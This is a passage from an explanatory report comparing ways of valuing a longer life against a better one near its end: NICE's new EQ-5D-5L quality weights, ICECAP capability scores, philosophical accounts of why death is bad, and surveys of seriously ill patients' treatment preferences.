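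The worst state, with the most severe answer to all five questions, has a weight of −0.567, close to the −0.594 in the old value set. But *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Alava and Wailoo, 2026) reports that the average weight across all possible states rose from 0.137 to 0.322. Anxiety, depression and problems with usual activities now lower the weight by relatively more than before.

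The share of states below zero also depends heavily on the value set. OHE puts it at nearly a third in the 1990s set and about 5% in the 2018 set. For the new set, it is roughly 13%, estimated from the average and spread that Biz and colleagues report and assuming the weights follow a bell curve. The same method gives 33% for the 1990s set, close to the actual share, so it seems to work reasonably well.

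Few people in the general population are in such states. *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) applied the new weights to a 2017 health survey of 7,169 adults in private households, and 1.2% scored below zero. The survey left out care homes and other institutions, where very poor health is more common.

Among adults who called their own health very bad, the average was 0.243 with the new weights and 0.313 with the 2018 weights. The invented patient's weight of 0.2 for intensive care is therefore not far from what some people living at home report. Raising that weight to 0.243 would put intensive care ahead of comfort care.

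### How the new weights shift the balance

NICE adopted the new value set on 27 August 2026. Biz and colleagues had already estimated its effect by recalculating 39 decisions from 37 NICE appraisals published between 2016 and 2024. They converted the old quality weights in each economic model to the new scale and left everything else the same. NICE summarises the results as medians:

| Type of medicine | Decisions | Change in QALYs gained | Change in cost per QALY gained |
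|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer medicines | 17 | +13.7% | −12.0% |
| Other medicines that extend life | 11 | +9.6% | −8.8% |
| Other medicines that do not extend life | 11 | −37.0% | +58.8% |

The last group includes treatments for migraine, psoriasis, ulcerative colitis and sleep apnoea. All 11 decisions in that group moved against the medicine. All 17 cancer decisions moved in the medicine's favour, as did 7 of the 11 decisions on other life-extending medicines.

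This happens because the new weights are higher and closer together. Suppose, for illustration, that the new value set raises a weight of 0.2 to 0.3 and a weight of 0.55 to 0.62. An extra year of life in the better state used to add 0.55 QALYs and now adds 0.62. A medicine that lifts a patient from the worse state to the better one for a year used to add 0.35 QALYs and now adds 0.32. Extending life has become more valuable and improving it less valuable, even though the treatments' effects on patients are the same.

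The same change would reverse the ranking in the invented case. Intensive care would come to 0.30 QALYs and comfort care to 0.26, even though the patient's prognosis and experience would be the same as before.

Part of the compression comes from the old value set's extra deduction of 0.269 for any state that included an answer of "extreme problems", as 211 of the 243 states did. A medicine that moved a patient out of extreme pain could therefore raise the value of their health state by an extra 0.269, as long as no other answer was still extreme.

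The effect on funding can be large. A medicine that costs £12,000 more than the existing treatment and adds 0.4 QALYs has an extra cost of £30,000 per QALY. If the gain shrinks by 37%, that rises to about £47,600 per QALY. This would take the medicine from the middle of NICE's benchmark range (£25,000 to £35,000) to well above it.

NICE cautions that 11 decisions are too few to support a general figure for medicines that only improve quality of life. Most of those medicines added very few QALYs, so a small price cut could lower the cost per QALY substantially, and NICE does not expect much effect on patients' access. However, it accepts in its April 2026 evidence review that people with some chronic and disabling conditions could lose out. *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), an article for the pharmaceutical industry's trade body, reports that the trade body checked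 71 appraisals, found the same pattern, and concluded that patients could lose access to some medicines. The trade body's members sell those medicines, but the direction of the effect follows from the two value sets. The size is less certain, because it depends on a statistical conversion between the two forms and on which appraisals the researchers picked.

A new value set can also change the QALY totals much more than it changes the difference between two treatments. Schouten, Frederix and colleagues (2026), in *Choice and impact of EQ-5D-5L value set in cost-utility analyses*, scored a trial of 1,360 dialysis patients with value sets from several European countries. Over about two years, the patients averaged 1.287 QALYs with the old UK weights and 1.437 with the new ones. The advantage of one form of dialysis over the other stayed between 0.045 and 0.058 QALYs across the value sets. Patients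 on the better-scoring form lived about nine days longer on average over the two years and had a slightly higher quality of life, so there was no trade-off between length and quality. The choice of value set matters more when one option offers a much longer life and the other a much better one, as in the invented case.

NICE also adjusts for severity, multiplying the QALYs gained by 1.2 or 1.7 when a condition takes away a large enough amount or share of a patient's expected future QALYs. This makes it easier to fund medicines for severe illness, but the multiplier is the same whether the QALYs come from longer life or better life.

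The public's answers also depend on whether people are asked about their own lives, as they were for the value set, or about health service spending. OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* notes that when researchers ask how the health service should spend money on patients near the end of life, many people put better quality ahead of longer survival. The new value set tends to shift NICE's calculations towards longer survival instead.

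## Do health measures based on capability escape the problem?

Health measures based on capability only partly escape the problem. Some health economists measure what people are able to do and be, an idea close to empowerment, using questionnaires that also cover enjoyment and suffering. A year in pain therefore scores lower than a comfortable year. But no life can score below death on these scales, so extra time never lowers the total, however bad that time is.

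### Sen's capability approach

The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes functionings, which are what a person does and is, from capabilities, which are what the person has a real opportunity to do and be. In his best-known example, a person who is fasting and a person who is starving are both undernourished, but only the one who is fasting could choose to eat. Capability, like empowerment, depends on what someone could do, whether or not they do it.

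Unlike empowerment, capability gives weight only to some opportunities. According to *Proxy responses to ICECAP-A*, these are opportunities to be or do things that a person has reason to value. Somebody therefore has to decide which opportunities to list. According to *The Relative Impacts of Disease on Health Status and Capability Wellbeing*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum prefers one list for all contexts, whereas Sen thinks different contexts call for different lists.

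Health economists took up the capability approach because care can do more than improve health. In *Scoring the Icecap-A Capability Instrument. Estimation of a UK General Population Tariff*, Flynn, Huynh and colleagues (2013) give the example of a wheelchair, which does not make an older person healthier but lets them get about independently. They argue that it is difficult to use a standard QALY analysis to compare the wheelchair with a treatment that slightly improves health.

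### The ICECAP questionnaires

Several capability questionnaires belong to a family called ICECAP. ICECAP-A is for adults in general, and the ICECAP Supportive Care Measure is for people near the end of life. Researchers in the UK chose the topics of both by interviewing people about what mattered to them. Roughly sorted, the topics are:

| | Mainly options | Mainly experiences | Mainly relationships and care |
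|---|---|---|---|
| ICECAP-A | Autonomy, achievement | Stability, enjoyment | Attachment |
| Supportive Care Measure | Choice, preparation | Physical suffering, emotional suffering | Love and affection, dignity, support |

The sorting is rough because ICECAP-A phrases even experiences as abilities, with answers that begin "I am able to" or "I can have". Stability, for example, means being able to feel settled and secure, and enjoyment means being able to have enjoyment and pleasure. The Supportive Care Measure records experience more directly. Its answers run from "never" to "most of the time", with the order reversed for the two questions on suffering (Dams, Huynh and colleagues, 2021, *German tariffs for the ICECAP-Supportive Care Measure (ICECAP-SCM)*).

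Each question has four possible answers, so the five questions in ICECAP-A can describe 4⁵ = 1,024 states, and the seven in the Supportive Care Measure can describe 4⁷ = 16,384. *Assessing the capability to experience a 'good death'* says the Supportive Care Measure is meant to be used alongside a general measure such as ICECAP-A.

### How the public sets the values

Flynn and colleagues used a method called best-worst scaling, in interviews with 413 British adults. Each person considered 16 imagined lives. One life might combine high autonomy and achievement with middling stability and little attachment or enjoyment. The person picked the best and the worst thing about each life, and a statistical model turned these choices into values:

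| | Level 1 (none) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 (full) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | −0.0008 | 0.1013 | 0.1915 | 0.2221 |
| Attachment | −0.0239 | 0.0964 | 0.1890 | 0.2276 |
| Autonomy | 0.0063 | 0.0836 | 0.1560 | 0.1881 |
| Achievement | 0.0210 | 0.0909 | 0.1588 | 0.1811 |
| Enjoyment | −0.0026 | 0.0693 | 0.1540 | 0.1811 |

A person's score is the sum of one value from each row. The two topics that are mainly about options, autonomy and achievement, make up 37% of the scale. Gains at the bottom count for more than gains at the top. For example, going from no attachment to a little adds 0.12, while the last step to full attachment adds 0.04. Goal-based power also favours people who have least, but in that case the preference comes from a formula its designers chose.

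Huynh, Coast and colleagues (2017) surveyed 6,020 members of the UK public for *Values for the ICECAP-Supportive Care Measure (ICECAP-SCM) for use in economic evaluation*, and Dams and colleagues later surveyed 2,996 Germans about the same measure. Besides the best-worst task, both surveys asked people to choose between two imagined states. The British and German values were similar when they came from the best-worst task alone but differed when the researchers combined the two tasks, so the weights depend partly on how researchers put the question.

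### What zero means

The values for the lowest answers to all five questions add up to 0, and those for the highest add up to 1, in both cases exactly. A few individual values in the table are slightly negative, but no complete state has a negative value. The Supportive Care Measure also runs from 0 for no capability to 1 for full capability.

Respondents in these surveys did not compare any state with death. A dead person scores 0 because the dead have no capabilities. The University of Bristol's *Use of ICECAP in decision making*, a guide from the measures' developers, stresses that this zero means a lack of capability and is not a judgement of how good any state is compared with death. Flynn and colleagues add that although death implies no capability, a living person could also have none. However, when an analyst multiplies scores by time, being dead and living with no capability both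 contribute zero.

*Drop Dead* (2020), a research paper from OHE, explains that QALYs can be negative because their zero is set at being dead. An ICECAP total cannot be negative because it is a sum of scores multiplied by lengths of time, and neither can be below zero. A year in the worst state leaves the total unchanged, and a year in any better state raises it. Empowerment has the same lower bound, so a patient's terrible last months cannot reduce the total under either measure.

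Flynn and colleagues explain that they chose ICECAP's zero to identify people in great need, not to build a "super-QALY" for comparing length of life with quality. Even so, *ICECAP-O, the current state of play*, a review of the version for older people, found five economic evaluations that combined scores with time, under names that included "capability QALY" and "QALY".

### Years of full capability

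A year lived at a score of 1 counts as one year of full capability, and other periods of life count in proportion to their length and score. Suppose that in intensive care, the patient in the invented case is at level 2 for stability and attachment and level 1 for everything else, which gives a score of 0.222. At home, the patient is at level 3 for stability and attachment and level 2 for everything else, which gives a score of 0.624.

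Intensive care: 1 year × 0.222 = 0.22 years of full capability

Comfort care: 5/12 of a year × 0.624 = 0.26 years of full capability

Comfort care scores higher, so the measure can favour a shorter life. But if the patient could have even a little enjoyment in intensive care, intensive care's score would rise to 0.294, above comfort care's 0.26.

That second result depends on the score given to death. If people thought death was as good as a state scoring 0.1, we would have to subtract 0.1 from each option's total for every year of life. The totals would then be 0.19 for intensive care and 0.22 for comfort care, and the ranking would reverse again. We cannot determine death's score from the best-worst survey, because no respondent traded capability for length of life.

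Flynn and colleagues discuss ways to find out, and reject the shortcut of having people rank death as just another state. The statistical models use how inconsistently people choose between two options to estimate how far apart those options are, so they can't estimate how far death is from other states for someone who would never choose it. A better method is to make length of life one of the things people trade off.

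*A choice experiment of older patients' preferences for kidney failure treatments* (2024) did something similar with 327 British patients, whose median age was 77. They chose between treatments that differed in survival, capability (how well patients could still do important activities), and where and how often treatment took place. Patients cared more about survival when the treatment left them more capable, and favoured higher survival only if their capability was preserved. This fits with multiplying time by capability, but it also suggests that, for some patients, extra life stops being worth having well before capability reaches zero. The experiment did not use ICECAP scores, so it doesn't show where on that scale the point would lie.

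### Years of sufficient capability

Some economists think public services should aim for enough capability, not the maximum. They count years of sufficient capability, in which gains above a threshold add nothing. *Assessing a facilitated social network intervention for health outcomes*, a trial with lonely and isolated people, set the threshold at level 3 for all five topics, a state which has a value of 0.849.

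In the invented case neither option exceeds level 3 on any topic, so both scores are simply divided by 0.849. Intensive care comes to 0.26 years of sufficient capability and comfort care to 0.31, and the order stays the same. The choice of measure matters for people who are better off. Compare ten months at the threshold with nine months at full capability:

| | Months of full capability | Months of sufficient capability |
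|---|---|---|
| Ten months at the threshold | 8.5 | 10 |
| Nine months at full capability | 9 | 9 |

Sufficient capability favours the longer life here, because improvements beyond "enough" cannot make up for lost time. It leaves the lower bound unchanged, since a month with no capability still counts as 0.

### How ICECAP differs from empowerment

| | Empowerment measures | ICECAP |
|---|---|---|
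| What counts | All distinguishable outcomes, or all listed goals | Five or seven capabilities |
| Weights | None | Set by surveys of the public |
| Suffering | Matters only if it limits what a person can do or reach | Lowers the score directly |
| Source of the score | A model of what the person's actions can bring about | The person's answers to a questionnaire |

The short list prevents some absurd results. The bedside switches more than double the patient's empowerment in intensive care, but they would probably not raise autonomy on ICECAP-A by even one level, which is worth 0.08. Constant pain relief from nurses can lower empowerment, but it raises the score on the Supportive Care Measure, which counts any loss of control separately under choice.

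The drawback is that the weights are averages across the public. A dying patient who cares only about being free of pain gets a score that also reflects dignity, support and preparation, in proportions that other people set. Heitzig and Potham, who also draw on Sen, avoid such weights by treating all goals alike, but this serves the patient no better.

### When ICECAP and EQ-5D disagree

A British trial of morphine used both measures with patients similar to the one in the invented case. *Morphine for chronic breathlessness (MABEL) in the UK* (Atter, Hall and colleagues, 2025) analysed 140 people with long-term breathlessness, nearly all from lung disease, who took either low-dose morphine or a placebo for 56 days.

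| Difference with morphine | EQ-5D-5L | Supportive Care Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Day 28 | +0.05 | −0.03 |
| Day 56 | +0.01 | −0.04 |

The morphine group scored better than the placebo group on EQ-5D but worse on the Supportive Care Measure, which measures capability. None of the differences was statistically significant, so chance could explain the whole disagreement. Atter and colleagues suggest that time in hospital may have reduced capability, since the morphine group spent 54 nights there compared with 17 for the placebo group, and that pain relief may have raised the EQ-5D scores. The second explanation is weaker, because the Supportive Care Measure also covers physical suffering and the early improvement in pain did not last.

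*Capability instruments in economic evaluations of health-related interventions* reviewed ten evaluations and found similar conflicts in some of them. In one, on foot ulcers in people with diabetes, QALYs fell while capability rose. In another, on declining health in older people, QALYs rose while capability fell. In studies of visual impairment and schizophrenia, the two measures gave nearly identical results.

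A larger British trial, Prepare for Kidney Care, compared preparing for dialysis, which is meant to prolong life, with preparing for gentler care without it. The trial followed 445 older people at 31 kidney units for an average of 4.5 years, according to the International Society of Nephrology's *ISN-UKKA Webinar* (2026). The main result, reported in Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Palliativmedizin* (2026), is that forgoing dialysis need not mean a worse quality of life or an earlier death. The trial's protocol, *Preparing for responsive management versus preparing for renal dialysis*, provides for an analysis of cost per QALY and per year of full or sufficient capability, which would show whether the measures rank the two plans differently.

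### Capability or satisfaction?

Critics object that ICECAP answers mix what people can do with how they feel. A depressed person may answer that they cannot have any enjoyment even though their opportunities have not changed. A contented person may report plenty of capability because they have stopped wanting what they cannot have. Dams and colleagues accept that such measures rest on subjective perception.

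Evidence from hospices is consistent with the objection. *An analysis of the construct validity and responsiveness of the ICECAP-SCM* found that scores on the Supportive Care Measure were strongly associated with a quality-of-life scale for seriously ill people. They also correlated with a two-question screen for depression, and less closely with EQ-5D-5L. But these correlations do not establish the direction of causation, because losing capabilities could itself make people depressed.

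Mixing opportunity with satisfaction is a flaw for Sen's purposes, since his approach is supposed to separate the two. But it is partly an advantage when the choice is between a longer life and a more comfortable one, because a measure that excluded feelings would be closer to a pure count of options and would leave out suffering, as empowerment does.

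## Is death bad because it ends options or because it ends good experience?

Most philosophers who think death can be bad for the person who dies say it is bad because of the good life it takes away. On this view, called the deprivation account, a death that spares someone a bad life is not bad for them. Empowerment objectives imply a different view, the option-loss account, on which death is bad because it removes all future options. On this account, death can never be good for the person who dies.

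### The deprivation account

Nagel (1970) argues in *Death* that if death is an evil, it can only be because of what it takes from us, since being dead has no unpleasant features of its own. He also argues that we do not value bodily survival alone, observing that almost everyone would be indifferent between dying now and falling now into a coma that lasts twenty years and ends in death.

Fred Feldman turned the idea into a calculation, which Draper (1999) discusses in *Disappointment, Sadness, and Death*. It compares two whole lives:

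badness of a death = value of the life the person would otherwise have had − value of the life they had

Feldman imagines dying in an accident on a flight to Europe. If his life is worth 500 with the accident and 1,100 if he survives to enjoy his retirement, dying makes his life worth 600 less.

The answer can also be negative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) imagines Hilda, who dies painlessly at 25 and would otherwise have lived for another 30 years. In one version she would have had 25 good years followed by 5 bad ones. In the other she would have had 25 bad years followed by 5 good ones. To put invented numbers on this, count each good year as 1 and each bad year as −1, and suppose that her first 25 years were all good:

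Good future: (25 + 25 − 5) − 25 = 20

Bad future: (25 − 25 + 5) − 25 = −20

Dying at 25 makes Hilda worse off by 20 in the first version and better off by 20 in the second, even though in the second she misses five good years at the end.

In *Well-being and death*, Bradley (2009) makes the same kind of comparison and combines it with hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. But the deprivation account doesn't require hedonism. Other philosophers count fulfilled desires as goods, and Nagel's list of life's goods includes perception, activity and thought. A deprivation theorist could also count freedom of choice as one good among several.

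Draper accepts Feldman's calculation of how much worse off death leaves a person, but not his description of that loss as a terrible misfortune. Failing to find Aladdin's lamp also leaves people much worse off than finding it would, yet nobody should grieve over that. For Draper, a lost benefit is clearly a misfortune when the person was very likely to receive it. That likelihood matters for how sad a death is, but a patient choosing between treatments only needs to compare how well off each would leave them.

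### Epicurus's objection

The Greek philosopher Epicurus (341–270 BC) denied that death could be bad for anyone. He argued that everything good or bad lies in sensation, and the dead have none. He added that death and the person who dies are never present at the same time. The usual answer is that something can harm people by preventing good experiences, even if it causes no bad ones. Someone who is unconscious during a joyful occasion has lost something, even if they never feel the loss. Some philosophers add that the harm need not happen at a particular time, because it consists in a comparison between two whole lives.

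Bradley holds that death is bad for a person during the time after death when they would have been living well. This requires the dead to have a level of well-being, which Bradley sets at zero. Luper (2009), in a review of *Well-being and Death*, objects that having no level is different from having a level of zero, just as the number 5 has no temperature rather than a temperature of zero. But Luper accepts that a period containing nothing good or bad for a person has a value of zero for them, which is all the calculation requires. On this scale, a bad enough period of life has a value below zero.

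### The option-loss account

In empowerment objectives, zero is the bottom of the scale. Salge and colleagues designed their measure for machines and did not offer it as a theory of death, but it implies one:

badness of a death = options the person would otherwise have had − 0

The power a person loses by dying can't be negative. If Hilda would have had 4 bits of power in each of her 30 remaining years, she loses 120 bits by dying at 25, whether those years would have been good or bad. The loss is zero at best, as it would be for someone who was never going to regain consciousness. Under some versions of goal-based power, death does score higher than survival, but not because the person is suffering.

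If lives are valued by counting options, a shorter life with more options can rank above a longer one with fewer, but dying today never ranks above continuing to live.

Nagel comes close to this position in the reprinted version of the essay. He says that if we set aside everything that makes experience better or worse, what remains is "emphatically positive", so life can be worth living even when the bad outweighs the good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this to mean that any conscious life is worth prolonging, however miserable, and objects that people would rather be sedated than feel the surgeon's knife. Nagel's wording is more cautious and allows that enough suffering could perhaps outweigh the value of experience. The surgical example is a greater problem for the option-loss account, which makes no such allowance. Almost everyone wants sedation during surgery, even though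 it removes the few options a patient has on the operating table and gives none in return.

McMahan (1988), in *Death and the Value of Life*, criticises Nagel for measuring death against the good things we can imagine a longer life containing, since we can imagine bad futures just as easily. If only the good ones count, death is an evil even for someone whose actual future would not be worth living, and it is hard to see how euthanasia could ever benefit anyone. McMahan instead compares death with what would have happened if the person had lived. McMahan was not writing about empowerment, which counts only outcomes the person could bring about. But an option count also treats possible futures as valuable whether or not they would be good to live through.

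### Two patients

Two hypothetical patients, each with 12 months to live, show how much the two accounts differ. One has severe nerve pain that no drug relieves, but still walks, talks and manages their own affairs. The other is almost completely paralysed but enjoys music and company, and is content, as some people with locked-in syndrome say they are. Quality weights are a proxy for how good each life is for the person living it.

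| | Many options, severe pain | Few options, content |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment in each month | 4 bits | 1 bit |
| Quality weight | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| Loss from dying now, option-loss account | 48 bits | 12 bits |
| Loss from dying now, deprivation account | −0.2 QALYs | 0.7 QALYs |

On the option-loss account, the first patient's death is four times as bad as the second's. On the deprivation account, the first patient is slightly better off dying now, and the second loses most of a good year.

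The deprivation account gives the more believable answer for the patient in pain. An example of Nagel's makes the contented patient a harder case. An intelligent adult suffers a brain injury that leaves him with the mind of a contented infant, and a custodian meets all his needs. He doesn't mind his condition, but most people would think something terrible had happened to him. An option count explains why, since he has lost nearly everything he could once do. A hedonist has to argue that the man's old life would have been more pleasant, which might not be true.

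However, the example shows only that the injury was bad for him. An option count also implies that his death afterwards would matter little, and the example doesn't show that. The loss of his intellect and adult relationships could explain the misfortune without appeal to the number of options.

### The case for options

People value having choices partly for their own sake. A prisoner whose guards happen to serve exactly the meals he would have ordered still lacks something a free person has. Nagel says that possibilities matter as much to how well a person's life goes as the capacity to suffer and enjoy.

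This is a good reason to count options, but not to count only options. On ICECAP-A, with values set by the British public, autonomy and achievement make up only 37% of the scale. Nagel also suspects that describing death as a loss of possibilities leaves something out. If we discovered that we could have been born thousands of years earlier, we would not feel about the possible years we had missed as we feel about death.

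The other argument for options is that people change their minds. A patient who sees no point in another month may find one when the month comes, and death rules that out. Treatment often leaves more chance to reconsider, because a patient who accepts a breathing machine can later ask doctors to withdraw it. An assistant that can't predict what someone will want therefore has some reason to keep them alive.

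The strength of that reason depends partly on what gives people reason to live. The philosopher Bernard Williams distinguished desires that give a person reason to go on living, which he called categorical, from desires that do not. A woman who wants to die may still want food and warm clothes while she lives, but these desires give her no reason to stay alive. A father who wants to give his daughter a good start in life does have a reason, because he can help her only if he survives. Williams thought that a death which thwarts categorical desires is a misfortune, but that anyone who lived long enough would run out of them and become intolerably bored.

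Critics reply that people acquire new interests. Williams doubted this would help, since someone who had replaced all their deepest desires might not clearly be the same person, and their life might have little to do with what the original person wanted from survival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that we can reasonably look forward to fulfilling desires we don't yet have, especially if we change gradually. Hauskeller (2021) defends Williams in *When Death Comes Too Late*.

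Williams's distinction is more useful here than his conclusion about immortality, because that dispute is about extremely long lives and a dying patient rarely has time to replace one set of interests with another. A patient who wants above all to see a grandchild born has a strong reason to accept a harsh treatment until the birth and perhaps little reason to continue it afterwards. An option count assigns the same value to the months before and after the birth if they contain the same number of options.

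### How much a future self counts

McMahan argues in *It Might Have Been!* that the strength of people's interest in a future benefit depends on how large the benefit is and how closely they are connected to the future self who will receive it. The connections include memory, character, beliefs and intentions. McMahan calls this a time-relative interest. For example, if we multiply the two factors using invented numbers, a benefit worth 10 counts for 9 when the connection is 0.9, but only 3 when it is 0.3.

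McMahan uses the account mainly to explain why death seems a smaller misfortune for a fetus than for an adult, but it also applies to patients whose illness is destroying their memory and character. The good things in such a patient's later months count for less now because the person who receives them will be less closely connected to the present patient, whereas an option count gives those months full weight.

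McMahan thinks death does little harm to a fetus because it has almost no interest in its own future. One objection is that injuring a fetus would then seem just as harmless. McMahan replies that an injured fetus normally grows into a person whose interests the injury will frustrate, whereas if the fetus dies, those interests never exist.

The same reasoning weakens the argument from changes of mind. Keeping a patient alive in pain frustrates interests the patient will actually have, whereas death frustrates only the interests they have today, because the wishes they might have formed later never arise. So future pain is a stronger reason against prolonging life than possible future wishes are for prolonging it.

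McMahan also suggests that weaker connections may reduce the importance of suffering less than that of other things. Suppose someone stays conscious for 40 hours while their brain cells are rearranged, so that false memories and a new character replace the old ones. If they knew that torture would follow, they would still have good reason to fear it.

### Prolonging a dying patient's life

McMahan describes a man called Mort who dies of cancer at 30. Compared with the life he would have had without cancer, his death is a tragedy. But suppose a haemorrhage is about to kill him, and a drug could prevent it, leaving him a few more days in agony. Death from the haemorrhage may be better for him than those days. McMahan uses the first comparison to judge how unfortunate Mort is. Mort's doctors need the second, because they cannot offer him a life without cancer.

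On the deprivation account, they should prevent the haemorrhage if Mort's remaining days would be good for him on balance, and let it happen if those days would be bad. On the option-loss account, they should prevent it as long as he can still influence anything. Neither account gives them a reason to prolong his life if he is permanently unconscious.

The deprivation account often supports more treatment too. Suppose the patient in the invented case has spent five months at home and is about to die, but a breathing machine could give them one more month. At a quality weight of 0.2, the month is worth about 0.02 QALYs, so both accounts support it. If pain lowers the weight to −0.1, the extra month is bad on the deprivation account but still good on the option-loss account, because the patient would have 2 bits of empowerment.

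When the patient first chooses between the two plans, the accounts give different answers even at the original weight, as the totals in bits and QALYs did.

To apply the deprivation account, someone has to judge how good the remaining time would be, and a doctor or an assistant could easily get this wrong. Counting options avoids this judgement, which is much of its appeal to designers who doubt that machines can infer what people want. But a competent patient can make the judgement and tell the doctor or assistant.

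## What do seriously ill patients choose when longer life brings more burden?

Most seriously ill patients would go through a hard treatment to get back the health they had. Most would refuse treatment and die rather than survive with severe disability or severe mental impairment. A minority want as much time as possible in almost any condition, and others won't give up what they care about most for any amount of extra time.

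### Burden and outcome

Fried, Bradley and colleagues (2002), in *Understanding the treatment preferences of seriously ill patients*, questioned 226 people aged 60 or older whose life expectancy was limited by cancer, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each question offered a treatment, with death from the disease as the alternative. Treatment burden covered the length of the hospital stay, the number of tests and how invasive the procedures were.

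| Treatment | Would refuse it |
|---|---|
| Low burden, return to current health | 1.3% |
| High burden, return to current health | 11.2% |
| Survival with severe functional impairment | 74.4% |
| Survival with severe cognitive impairment | 88.8% |

The last three figures are percentages of the patients who accepted the first treatment. About one in nine of them declined when the burden was heavier, and three quarters or more declined when the outcome was bad. When the outcome was uncertain, fewer patients accepted treatment as the risk grew, and more declined because of a risk of severe impairment than because of a risk of death. Many of these patients therefore considered severe impairment worse than death. The answers did not differ by diagnosis.

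Hospital patients differ just as much when asked about particular procedures. In *Older patients and intensive care*, a 2026 study of older people admitted as emergencies, one group refused all five life-sustaining measures and another accepted them all. Patients accepted intensive care most often and artificial nutrition least often. Those with more distress, illness or impairment were less willing overall to accept treatment.

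### The price of a bad ending

Rubin, Buehler and Halpern (2020) asked 180 seriously ill hospital patients how much life they would give up to avoid intensive treatment at the end. The patients imagined having at most five more years and chose between living all five with more intensive care at the end and living a shorter time with less intensive care. A patient who found five years with the more intensive care and four with the less intensive care equally good valued avoiding the more intensive care at one year of life. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, 58% of the patients had already been in intensive care.

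Sacrifices of that size are hard to reconcile with measures that add up time. *Quality of death* (2004) surveyed the general public and found that three quarters of people would shorten a healthy life to get better care while dying in intensive care. The median sacrifice was 8.3 months. If dying takes a month, the new UK weights imply that replacing a month in the worst possible state with a month in full health gains the equivalent of 1.6 healthy months, so a QALY calculation would count giving up 8.3 months as a large mistake. Summed bits would count it as a larger one, because a month in intensive care can't score below zero, and avoiding it is therefore worth at most one month at home. People who make the trade seem to care about how their life ends as well as how long the ending lasts.

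### Quality first or length first?

The largest recent set of answers from patients comes from GAP70+, an American trial in community cancer clinics. In *Outcomes of Older Adults With Advanced Cancer Who Prefer Quality of Life*, Richardson and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 706 participants aged 70 or older (mean age 77) who had incurable cancer and at least one age-related impairment and were starting a new drug treatment. When asked which mattered more, 506 (71.7%) chose maintaining their quality of life and 59 (8.4%) chose extending survival.

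Richardson and colleagues expected patients who put survival first to live longer, and those who put quality of life first to have fewer side effects and hospital stays. They found no significant difference between the groups in survival, serious side effects or hospital stays. Doctors were also equally likely to modify treatment at the outset in both groups. The ASCO Post's *Treatment Modifications and Outcomes for Older Adults With Advanced Cancer* quotes their conclusion that cancer care may not be responding to what patients want.

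The evidence is fairly strong on treatment changes but weaker on outcomes, because so few patients put survival first. The rate of hospital stays in one group could have been from 61% lower to 41% higher than in the other. The sample also excluded patients who had refused further cancer drugs, so it may understate how many older patients put quality of life first.

*Quality or quantity of life* (Aleixo, Ani and Sedhom, 2025), a smaller American study, points the same way. It followed 181 cancer patients aged 65 or older, 82 of whom gave quality of life as their only priority. Similar shares of these patients and the others received standard treatment (30% and 26%), and survival did not differ detectably between the two groups. Women and older patients were more likely to put quality first, but patients with functional impairments were not.

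The balance of opinion depends on who is asked. *Social and clinical determinants of preferences and their achievement* covers 138 older people receiving palliative care in London, Dublin and New York. In *Living longer or living better*, Thomsen, Trigui and colleagues (2026) surveyed survivors of head and neck cancer in Germany, most of whom were tumour-free at the time.

| | Quality first | Neither clearly first | Length first |
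|---|---|---|---|
| 706 older adults with advanced cancer | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| 138 older people in palliative care | 54% | 39% | 3% |
| 202 survivors of head and neck cancer | 53% | 25% | 22% |

A patient who puts quality first may still accept a lot of treatment. Thomsen and colleagues sorted people by their average agreement with nine statements, but the answers to individual statements were less consistent than the averages. Some 61% mostly or completely agreed that they would accept a treatment that was difficult to bear if it raised their chance of living longer by as little as one percent. Yet 55% agreed that they would only undergo life-prolonging treatment if they could go on leading a normal life, so at least some people must have agreed with both. Either they hoped that a normal life would follow the difficult treatment, or they had not settled the question.

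### How an experiment yields an exchange rate

General statements about quality and length don't say how much of one a person would give up for the other. A choice experiment can estimate this. Respondents choose repeatedly between treatments or lives that differ in several ways at once, and a statistical model gives each feature a number of points, so that the options people choose more often have more points. For two options:

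probability of choosing A = e^(points for A) / (e^(points for A) + e^(points for B))

Two options with equal points are each chosen half the time, and an option that leads by one point is chosen 73% of the time. The exchange rate follows by division:

months a symptom is worth = points lost to the symptom / points gained per extra month

If a symptom subtracts 0.6 points and each extra month of life adds 0.1, people would on average give up six months to be rid of the symptom.

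In *Patient and caregiver benefit‐risk preferences for nonmetastatic castration‐resistant prostate cancer treatment*, men whose cancer had not yet spread valued reducing cognitive problems from moderate to mild as much as 8.7 months of survival, and reducing them from mild to none as much as 3.6 months. The survival times in the experiment spanned only nine months, so it could not measure a larger trade-off. The 160 men in *Understanding what matters to metastatic castration‐resistant prostate cancer (mCRPC) patients*, whose cancer had spread, would give up 4.6 months of survival to go from severe fatigue to none and 3.1 months to go from severe nausea to none. Some of them would not compromise on their top priority at all, so their preferences cannot be expressed as a number of months.

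### What a month at home is worth

In *Population Preferences for Treatment in Life-Limiting Illness*, Kenny, Street and Hall (2025) asked 1,502 Australian adults to compare the last months of imaginary cancer patients. In each of the 15 questions, respondents read about three patients who had died, one after palliative care and two after chemotherapy, and chose the one whose last months had been best. The descriptions gave how many months each patient had spent in hospital and how many at home doing all, some or none of their usual activities.

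About 430 respondents seemed to answer at random. The other 1,070 fell into four groups. For three of these groups, the table gives the value of one extra month in each condition, where a month at home with all usual activities counts as 1. The values are calculated from the published points and averaged over the range of months the survey covered.

| | Home, all activities | Home, some activities | Admitted to hospital | Home, no activities |
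|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival group (33.5%) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Quality-of-life group (26.1%) | 1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Palliative care group (22.5%) | 1 | −0.4 | −2.0 | −3.1 |

The survival group wanted more time whatever their condition. For the quality-of-life group, eight extra months of being able to do some activities were worth about as much as four months of being able to do all of them, and extra time in hospital was slightly worse than no extra time. The palliative care group counted any month with limitations as a loss. The remaining 17.9% objected so strongly to palliative care that little else affected their choices, so estimates of how they trade length of life against quality would mean little.

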